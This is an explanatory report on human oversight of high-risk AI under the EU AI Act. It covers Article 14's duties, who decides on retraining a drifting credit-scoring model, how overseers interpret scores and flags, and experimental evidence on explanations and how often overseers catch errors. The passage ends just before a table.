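# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and who should decide when to retrain a model

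## What the AI Act requires of human overseers, and where retraining comes in

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and reserves its strictest product rules for those it classes as high-risk. One of those rules, Article 14 on human oversight, requires that people be able to follow what a high-risk system does, understand its output, and overrule or stop it.

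Many such systems rely on a model trained on past data. When conditions change, the model usually gets worse, and someone has to decide whether to retrain it on newer data. That decision is not in Article 14. It follows from duties elsewhere in the Act, which fall mainly on the company that provides the system and only partly on the people who oversee its use.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

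An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists areas of use where a bad decision can do serious harm, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Section B of Annex I includes the laws on cars, aircraft and, since an amendment in July 2026, machinery. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for these products to sector law, so Article 14 does not bind them directly.

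Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page explains the concern that a score can prevent someone from getting a loan.

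The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in their work. One organisation can be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

In an invented example, a bank's system handles 40,000 consumer loan applications a year, about 160 per working day, and estimates the probability that each applicant will default within 12 months. A loan officer sees that probability, which is the system's output, and decides on the application. All figures for this bank are assumptions. The bank's own modelling team built the system, so the bank is both provider and deployer. The bank has assigned human oversight to the loan officers, who are therefore its overseers. If the bank had bought the same system from a software company, it would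 be only a deployer and would depend on that company for most matters concerning the model itself.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 14(1) of the AI Act, providers must design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, testing and documentation.

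Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. At the bank, a built-in measure might be an on-screen warning when an applicant's income lies far outside the range in the training data. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a colleague rereads every refusal of a large loan.

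Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The overseer must be in a position to:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, above all where the output informs a person who decides, as it does at the bank;
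- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist (for a default probability of 8%, this starts with reading it as a frequency among similar applicants);
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

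The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the things on this list. The duty therefore concerns what the system makes possible. A provider can fulfil it with clear documentation, sensible displays and working controls, and the overseers may still repeatedly approve wrong scores. The paragraph sets no minimum catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that an overseer notices and corrects. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" loosens the duty further, since the five abilities need not reach equally far in every system. For example, a stop button matters more on a surgical robot, where it protects the patient, than on the bank's scoring system, where it mostly creates a backlog of applications.

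The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 counts against this reading, because it would be odd to call oversight effective if it never caught anything. But the Act gives no way to measure effectiveness, and the European standard on human oversight that might provide one is still a draft.

The article does not mention retraining. Points (d) and (e) give the overseer power over the use of the system, but not over the model. The closest the text comes is in point (a), which mentions "addressing" unexpected performance. That could well include filing a report that leads to retraining, but the overseer who files it is only asking for a remedy, which someone else chooses.

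### Taking part in a decision and supervising a system

"Oversight" covers two rather different jobs. The bank's loan officer takes part in every decision, because no applicant gets an answer until the officer has looked at the score and decided. The system could instead approve and refuse applications by itself while one supervisor watched on a dashboard and could step in. That supervisor would take part in hardly any decisions but would still count as an overseer. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

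Article 14 permits both. The clearest evidence is paragraph 5, which requires a person in each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

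For lending, data protection law sets the stricter limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and its recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The AI Act leaves such obligations in place. A bank that wanted its loan officers to supervise automated decisions rather than take part in them could therefore not rely on Article 14 of the AI Act alone.

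The choice between the two arrangements also determines what the overseer sees. The loan officer has the payslips and can spot that the system has read a monthly income as a yearly one. The supervisor sees only totals, so can't catch that mistake, but may notice that refusals have doubled within a few days.

### One score, many scores, and what happens over time

The phrase "monitoring the output" is also ambiguous, since it can mean judging one case or judging performance over many. An overseer deciding whether 8% is a sensible score for one applicant would look at that person's file, but checking whether about 8% of applicants with that score still default takes hundreds of files. One applicant who scored 8% and then defaulted does not prove the score wrong, because about eight in every hundred such applicants are expected to default.

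A numerical example shows how much the tasks differ. If the bank lends each year to 1,000 people whom the system scored at an 8% risk of default, it should expect 80 defaults. If those defaults are independent, the count will fall between about 63 and 97 in 19 years out of 20 (in a recession defaults cluster and the range is wider). A count of 120 would be a strong sign that the scores are too low. But if the same loans were divided equally among 20 loan officers, each would have 50 and should expect four defaults, or six at the higher rate. No officer could tell four from six by experience, and the defaults would probably be reported to the collections department anyway.

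To check the model's outputs, the bank needs labels, which are the true outcomes of its cases. The bank gets these labels late, because it cannot know that a borrower has stayed out of default for 12 months until the 12 months are over. It never gets labels for the people it turned down, because someone without a loan cannot default on it.

Drift is a change over time in the incoming data, or in how those data relate to the true outcome. The incoming data would change if the bank began to advertise on a comparison website and drew younger applicants. Their relationship to the outcome would change if interest rates rose and the same income and debts led to default more often. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls changes in the incoming data "distribution shift" and gives the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine produces images that look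 different from those the model learned on. It adds a less obvious cause, the feedback loop, in which the model's own outputs shape the data it later receives. Lending is prone to this because the bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, so its next model can learn only from those cases.

Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data and replacing the version in use. It differs in scale from anything in Article 14(4), such as an override, which changes the decision on one application. A retrained model changes the scores of all 40,000 applicants in the following year, including many that the old model scored correctly.

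### Who has to notice, and who can retrain

Several other articles are relevant to the decision to retrain, though none of them uses the word. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 72 but left the 2024 wording of Articles 12, 14, 15, 20 and 26 unchanged.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Omnibus softened a separate duty on AI literacy among staff in general, so organisations no longer have to ensure a particular level of it, but the requirement for competent overseers is unchanged. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, which gives these deployers a direct interest in the first kind of drift.

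Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. A financial institution meets the monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the duties to notify and suspend seem to remain.

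Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that providers and deployers can monitor them. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for the bank because its labels take 12 months to arrive, so it would delete each score before learning whether the score was any good. The intended-purpose requirement points to a longer period, within the limits of data protection law. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

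The European Commission's *Article 15* text sets the standard that the system has to meet. A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Either side can then cite a drop below the declared figure. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce feedback loops as far as possible in systems that "continue to learn" after release, but the Act does not define that phrase. It clearly covers a model that adjusts itself after every repaid loan. It is less certain whether it covers a model that people refit once a year and leave unchanged in between.

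The provider must keep monitoring the system after release, which Article 72 calls post-market monitoring. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on performance over the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. Deployers may supply some of this data. The definitions in Article 3 add the purpose of identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring system may include this work in the monitoring it already runs under financial law, as long as the protection is equivalent.

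Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system no longer conforms to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Retraining is one way to bring a drifted model back into conformity, and Article 20 is the closest the Act comes to requiring it. But the provider chooses the remedy, and could instead narrow the intended purpose, repair a faulty data feed or retire the system.

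A deployer that wants to retrain a system it has bought will often lack the training data and the technical access. If it has both, it is still subject to Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints from the consolidated text. Under that article, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose.

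Loan officers at the invented bank judge single scores and can overrule them. In that role they cannot see drift, and the Act does not require them to correct it. The modelling team holds the pooled records, carries out the bank's duties as provider, and can retrain the model. If the bank had bought its system, the vendor would have the duty to correct the model, but the bank would hold most of the evidence, because the applications, overrides and defaults all happen there. The Act addresses this by requiring the deployer to inform the provider "where relevant", which is a weak requirement. The buyer and vendor would do well to agree in the contract which figures to share and how often.

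Article 27 also requires a bank that uses credit scoring to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, and the bank must update it when any element of the assessment changes. Retraining that changes who is refused credit would be a natural reason for an update.

### Dates and guidance

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and in August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were late.

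| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with the product laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts that may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own law protects people equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a voluntary template for the post-market monitoring plan |
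| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements and duties (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) for Annex III systems, the bank's included |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for Annex I systems |

If the bank puts its system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Neither Article 111(2), which sets out this exemption, nor the recital explaining it settles whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change. If it does, the owner of an ageing model has a reason not to retrain it.

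The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73, which cover post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents, are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, concludes that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in products under Annex I, Section A. A sentence in the old text delayed the obligations for those products until August 2027, and the Omnibus removed it. On this reading, the Omnibus brought the monitoring duty forward by a year, although it was meant to grant more time. By the same reasoning, the duty would already apply to the provider of a credit-scoring system.

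The wording of Article 113, which sets the dates, supports the tracker's reading, but other provisions leave the Article 72 duty with little to apply to. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is itself among the postponed provisions, and so are the requirements that monitoring under Article 72 is supposed to check. The grace period also exempts existing systems from the whole Regulation, including Article 72, until their design changes after the postponed date. The duty therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027. But this is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a cautious provider would start collecting the data anyway, if only because labels take so long to arrive.

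As of December 2026, providers and deployers still have no official guidance on what Article 14 or Article 26 demands in practice. On 19 May 2026 the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, after missing a deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 June (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. These guidelines help the bank establish that its system is high-risk, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) expressly leave the requirements themselves, and the obligations of providers and deployers, to later guidelines that have not yet been issued. The guidance on monitoring plans is also outstanding; in July,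 *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), listed it among the Commission's remaining tasks.

Technical standards could fill some of the gap, because under the Act a system built to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing updated in October 2026, reports one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on providers' quality management. The European standards bodies published it after missing deadlines in April and August 2025, and the rest are still in development.

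## Interpreting a single output correctly

Under Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act, overseers must be able "to correctly interpret" a high-risk system's output, but the Act does not define "correctly". At the invented bank, the system gives an applicant an 8% probability of default. The loan officer might only need to know that this means about 8 in 100 such applicants default. A stricter reading would also require the officer to know how far to trust the number for this applicant, who may be self-employed when most people in the training data were employees. On the strictest reading, the officer would also have to know why the system produced 8% and not 3%. The difference matters to the provider, which can explain what a score means in a paragraph of the manual but needs extra software to give reasons for every score.

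### Which reading the Act supports

Point (c) leaves much open. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the overseer interprets the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Many such tools show why a model produced an output, so the phrase suggests that lawmakers had the reasons for an output in mind. But "for example" makes the tools one means among several, and "available" seems to cover only tools that exist, so a provider whose system has none would not automatically be in breach.

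Article 13, on instructions for use, is more informative. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Using a score appropriately requires knowing when it is unreliable, so this supports the reading about trust. The instructions must state the declared accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. The duty to help with reasons is weaker, because providers must describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The same qualifier applies to information for interpreting the output, although it is hard to think of a high-risk system whose output needs no interpretation.

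The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, published beside the Commission's proposal on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, would have required providers to use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. Users would also have had to know in general how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 includes neither requirement. A court could take this as a sign that lawmakers considered a general duty to explain and rejected it, although texts change in negotiations for many reasons.

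Commentators disagree, partly because they define the terms differently. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the Act, follows an EU expert group in calling a system interpretable if a person can correctly understand its outputs and assign meaning to them. It reserves "explainability" for information about why the system produced an output. On these definitions, point (c) requires an understanding of what an output means, but not of why the system produced it. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues object that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They tie interpretability to the complexity of the model's design, so a simple linear model is fully interpretable, but many high-performing models are not, no matter how good the manual is.

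Spain's AI supervisory agency leans towards explaining the reasons for an output. In a non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) argues that people must understand how a system works to monitor it. For point (c), it recommends moving from general to particular detail, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the output. It also addresses trust in its example of a system that grants social aid, where officials should learn how accurate the predictions have proved and how consistent they are across similar families. An engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, likewise lists explainability techniques as a way to comply with Article 13.

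On balance, the Act requires providers to enable overseers to know what an output means and when to distrust it. It requires reasons for the output only where the system can supply them. Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, adds some pressure to provide reasons, because an officer who doesn't know why a score was high will struggle to explain a refusal. But that article binds the deployer, and it covers the whole decision, not only the score.

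On any of these readings, an officer can interpret a score correctly and still make a loan that goes bad. An authority also can't always judge an interpretation by its result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that the unbiased true outcome of many oversight decisions will be difficult or impossible to identify. This is the case for applicants the bank refuses, because they never receive a loan to repay. An authority could still ask whether the officer understood the score given the evidence available at the time.

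### A score of 8%, before and after drift

A model is calibrated if, for every score *s*, the share of cases given that score that turn out positive is *s*. If the bank's model is calibrated, about 80 of every 1,000 borrowers scored at 8% will default. The outcome of a single loan can't confirm or refute that rate. An officer who treats 8% as a prediction that the applicant will repay has misread it.

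Calibration does not guarantee that a score is useful. If 5% of all borrowers default, a model that gave everyone a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between them. Calibration over a whole population can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 borrowers with a score of 8% are employees, of whom 52 default, and 200 are self-employed, of whom 28 default. The total of 80 defaults matches the score, but the rate is 6.5% among employees and 14% among the self-employed. An officer who knows only that 8% of borrowers with this score default will underestimate a self-employed applicant's risk by six percentage points. The group figures that Article 13 requires "when appropriate" would help if they included calibration.

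Now suppose that interest rates rise, and that of the next 1,000 borrowers with a score of 8%, 120 default. The instructions still define that score as 8 defaults in 100, so an officer who follows them underestimates the risk. If the bank breaks even at a default risk of 10%, the right decision also changes, because a loan that would make money at 8% loses money at 12%. The applicant's file does not reveal the higher risk, and neither would an explanation of the score, because the model still weighs income and debts as it did before.

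Correct interpretation therefore depends on monitoring, mostly by people other than the officers. Someone has to pool the outcomes, notice that borrowers scored at 8% are now defaulting at a rate of 12%, and tell the officers. Since labels take 12 months to arrive, officers could misread scores for a year or more before anyone can correct them. A sensible manual would at least date its evidence, for instance by stating that 8.1% of borrowers who took out loans in 2025 with scores between 7% and 9% defaulted. Officers could then see how old the evidence was and ask whether conditions had changed since.

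### A flag that is 90% accurate and usually wrong

Many systems produce a yes-or-no flag instead of a probability. Imagine a hospital system that flags scans for a disease present in 5% of patients. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the healthy patients unflagged. Among 1,000 patients, the results would on average be:

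| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32%. There are so many healthy patients that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the disease does. In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

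The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition. The same system's flags would be right 69% of the time at a base rate of 20%, but only 8% of the time at a base rate of 1%.

The system gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%. A flag raises the probability of disease from 5% to 32%, which may justify another test but is poor grounds for treatment. A doctor who knew only the accuracy figure might wrongly take a flag as 90% certain. The absence of a flag is much more reliable than a flag, since 855 of the 860 unflagged patients are healthy.

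Article 13 does not specifically require the provider to state the base rate or the share of flags that are right. But both are information that enables deployers to interpret the output, which is a good reason to read "where applicable" generously. The provider cannot calculate one share of correct flags for all deployers, because a specialist clinic sees more disease than a screening programme. Each deployer has to put its own base rate into the formula and recalculate when its mix of patients changes.

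### What interpretation tools show and leave out

Common interpretation tools describe the model or its data, and none directly tests whether an output is right. Feature importance, for example, divides a score among the applicant's characteristics. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average score, adds the applicant's characteristics one at a time and records how much each changes the score. It then averages each characteristic's effect over every order in which they could be added. If an applicant scores 8% and the average is 5%, SHAP might attribute +2.5 points to high debts, +1.5 to a new job and −1 to a clean payment record.

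The officer learns from this what moved the score, but not whether the debt figure is correct or whether debts deserve that much weight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that different explanation methods can conflict about the same model and case. Teodorescu and colleagues add that many of these tools are poor at detecting bias and can make a biased model look fair.

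A counterfactual shows a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result. The officer might learn that the applicant would have scored 5% with €4,000 less debt. This is easy to understand and useful to someone who wants to apply again. But there are usually many such changes, and the tool shows only one or a few. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the borrower. Someone who paid off the €4,000 by borrowing from a relative might get a better score without being any more likely to repay.

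A tool that retrieves similar cases shows the officer past borrowers who resemble the applicant and how their loans turned out. If 4 of the 50 most similar borrowers defaulted, that is consistent with a true default rate of 8%, but also with any rate from about 2% to 19%. The result depends on which characteristics the tool uses to measure similarity. It also includes only people the bank lent to, perhaps under better economic conditions.

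An uncertainty estimate is the closest thing the officer has to a measure of how far to trust a particular score. It gives a range around the score, such as 5% to 13% for a score of 8%. The range is easy to confuse with the score itself. The score is the estimated chance that the applicant will default, and the range shows how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate is often uncertain because the training data contained few similar people. Most methods assume that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones, so the range may stay narrow after drift, when it should widen. It also doesn't normally account for a mistyped income.

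### Whether explanations help people spot wrong outputs

A better understanding of an output should help an overseer judge whether it is correct. In recent experiments, explanations mostly did not help people do this. They tended to make people agree with the system more often, whether or not it was right.

In one of the clearest of these experiments, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 adults to judge whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 used-car listings, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in 75% of them, using the verdict of three independent experts as the correct answer. Half of the participants also received a written explanation. In a crossed design, half saw separate verdicts the model had produced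 from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

| What participants saw | False override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30.1% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 30.2% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 25.3% | 35.8% |

The top two rows compare all the participants by whether they saw explanations, and the bottom two compare the same people by type of verdict. With explanations, participants overturned less of the right advice but did not catch more of the wrong advice, and the small drop in their catch rate could be due to chance. The separate verdicts significantly lowered the catch rate. Participants seem to have taken agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had made the advice no more reliable when the two agreed.

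Explanations still raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because they made people agree more often with advice that was usually right. If an explanation made people agree five points more often with all advice, in 400 decisions with 300 right recommendations they would gain 15 correct decisions and lose 5. If only half of the recommendations were right, the gains and losses would cancel out, and if fewer than half were right, the explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions. An explanation that seems helpful at launch could therefore make decisions worse after severe drift. Even the participants who had both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

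Other studies with different tasks and measures had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the system's answer before its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, but their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them, although highly persuasive explanations had less effect. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations did not improve it further.

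The form of the explanation and the reader's background also seem to matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a participant's first choice was right and the system then suggested a wrong one. With text explanations, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience switched most often when shown bar charts, 59.0% of the time. General familiarity with AI does not reliably protect an overseer from being misled.

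People's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it works. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged having explanations more helpful than having none, and one said that reading them sometimes helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. But participants reported using the explanations less often when the system was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%). A provider that asked overseers only whether they liked the explanations would probably overestimate how well they work.

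These results create a tension within Article 14, because an interpretation tool supplied under point (c) can increase the automation bias that point (b) warns about. *Better together?*, a legal analysis by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), lists over-reliance among the side effects of explainability that limit what the Act's oversight rules can achieve.

Unlike the explanations in the other studies, the citations tested in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) moved people's judgements in the right direction in both experiments described here. The citations link each claim a chatbot makes about a dataset to the analysis steps behind it. In one crowdsourced experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either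 program code or no explanation. The experiments measured perceived accuracy rather than decisions.

This is probably because a citation gives the reader something to check. An explanation that low income raised the applicant's risk sounds plausible whether or not the income figure is right. A link from that figure to the payslip would let the loan officer see that the system had read a monthly salary as a yearly one. The link would not reveal drift, which can occur even when every figure in the file is correct.

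Most participants in such experiments have little at stake and have not used the system for long. A loan officer knows more about credit than a typical participant knows about car prices, and may do better. But the bank should test this assumption on its own officers before relying on it.

Explanations can be useful even if they help people catch few errors. A Universiteit Leiden (2026) summary of a podcast with Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who wrote a commentary on Article 14, describes people as "not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs" but able to give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. For example, an applicant who is told they were refused because of high debts can point out that they repaid the loan in question last year.

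### When the output is a language model's text

Language models make it hard to tell even what an output stands for. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring system in which another company's language model reads CVs, scores candidates against a job description and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for providers.

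A default probability has a definite meaning, and the bank can eventually check it against repayments. A language model's match score of 82 out of 100 can be read as a probability only if someone has established what happens to candidates with that score. Even then, people may disagree about what a good hire is, and one of the toolkit's questions for providers is whether their labels are subjective. Ordinary text is even vaguer. If the bank used a language model to summarise applications, "moderate debts" might mean €5,000 in one summary and €15,000 in another.

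Small differences between scores can also mislead recruiters. A recruiter who sees one candidate at 82 and another at 81 will probably prefer the first, although the gap may be smaller than the difference between two runs of the model on the same CV. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells recruiters that two scores do not differ by a statistically significant amount, and whether the instructions for use give guidance on near-identical scores. A provider could run the model repeatedly on the same CVs and show candidates as tied when their scores fall within the resulting margin.

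A language model can write an explanation of its own score, but that explanation is generated text, not a record of how the model reached the score. It might cite limited leadership experience when the layout of the CV lowered the score. The toolkit's questions on point (c) cover whether a third-party model generates the explanations, whether the provider has considered that they may be unreliable, and how it reduces that risk. A related question on Article 13 concerns how the provider verifies that the information shown to recruiters accurately reflects the process behind the output. The paper lists ablation tests as one form of evidence. An ablation test removes an item from a CV and measures how the score changes. If removing the leadership experience hardly changes the score, the explanation was probably wrong.

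How much the provider can test depends on its access to the model. It can apply feature-attribution methods to an open model's internal numerical representations of a CV, but with a closed model it has to rely mainly on varying the inputs, comparing the outputs and reading the developer's documentation. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act entitles companies building on a general-purpose model only to fairly high-level information about it. The developer has to give a detailed account of the model's design and training only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act relies on written agreements between the companies to provide the missing information, and the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary template terms for these agreements. A small provider may have little power to negotiate one, but it still has to show that its own system complies.

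The toolkit also includes a question on how, and how often, the provider checks that deployers interpret the output correctly. This is probably its most valuable question on interpretation, because people's impressions of explanations are a poor guide to how well they perform with them. But the toolkit has no pass mark, and Punzi and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work. A provider could start by giving recruiters summaries with known errors alongside the original CVs, and counting how many errors they find with and without the model's explanations.

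## How often overseers catch a wrong output

Overseers can remove some of the system's errors by rejecting wrong outputs, but they will sometimes reject a right output and add an error of their own. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how often they catch wrong outputs, how often they reject right ones, and how often the system is wrong.

### When overrides reduce the number of errors

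Suppose the invented bank's system also recommends whether to approve each loan, and 5% of its recommendations are wrong. A recommendation counts as wrong if it rests on a mistake that a thorough review of the file would reveal, such as a misread income. Recommending approval of a sound loan that later defaults through bad luck does not count.

Suppose an AI system gives a bank 40,000 loan recommendations a year, and 2,000 of them are wrong. If the loan officers catch 60% of the wrong ones, they correct 1,200 and leave 800. If they also overturn 5% of the 38,000 right recommendations, they create 1,900 new errors. The bank ends the year with 2,700 wrong decisions, or 6.75% of the total, compared with 2,000 if the officers had accepted every recommendation.

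In general, if the system's error rate is *e*, the catch rate is *c* and the false override rate is *f*, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*). This is lower than *e* only if:

catch rate × error rate > false override rate × share of right outputs, or *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If an officer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and the system errs in 5% of cases, oversight reduces total errors only if the officer wrongly overturns less than about 3.2% of correct recommendations. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or one correct recommendation in 165.

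By the same condition, overseers help only if the system errs in more than *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*) of cases, which is 7.7% for the officers in this example. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, they would reduce the error rate to 8.5%. If the bank then retrained the model and halved its error rate to 5%, the same officers, working in the same way, would introduce more errors than they corrected.

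Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right. The officers above override 3,100 recommendations and are right in 1,200 (39%). A senior colleague could estimate that share by reviewing a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the officers had missed. The rule holds for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but an officer who corrects a score might replace one wrong number with another.

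Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the example, the officers make 1.6 false overrides for every error they catch, so they do more good than harm if a caught error would have cost at least 1.6 times as much as a false override. If a caught error saves €3,000 on average and a false override costs €1,000, the officers save €3.6 million and lose €1.9 million. But if they mostly catch small slips and turn away good customers who wanted large loans, weighting the errors by cost makes the result worse than a simple count. Article 14 is also concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, not money.

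At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 40,000 files a year takes about 13,300 hours, roughly the work of eight full-time officers. That is 11 hours of review for each error caught if the system errs in 5% of cases, and 56 hours if it errs in 1%.

### Catch rates in radiology

Most of the measured catch rates come from radiology, where a biopsy or years of follow-up eventually establish who had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For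 inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to oversight as the Act describes it. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could see a first reader's marks. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists. In 1,760 readings, each of a single breast, the first reader was wrong 446 times. The second readers corrected 213 of these errors but also overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings.

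The table shows these results as catch rates and false override rates. It also includes results from the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues for participants who saw no explanation. The last column is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*).

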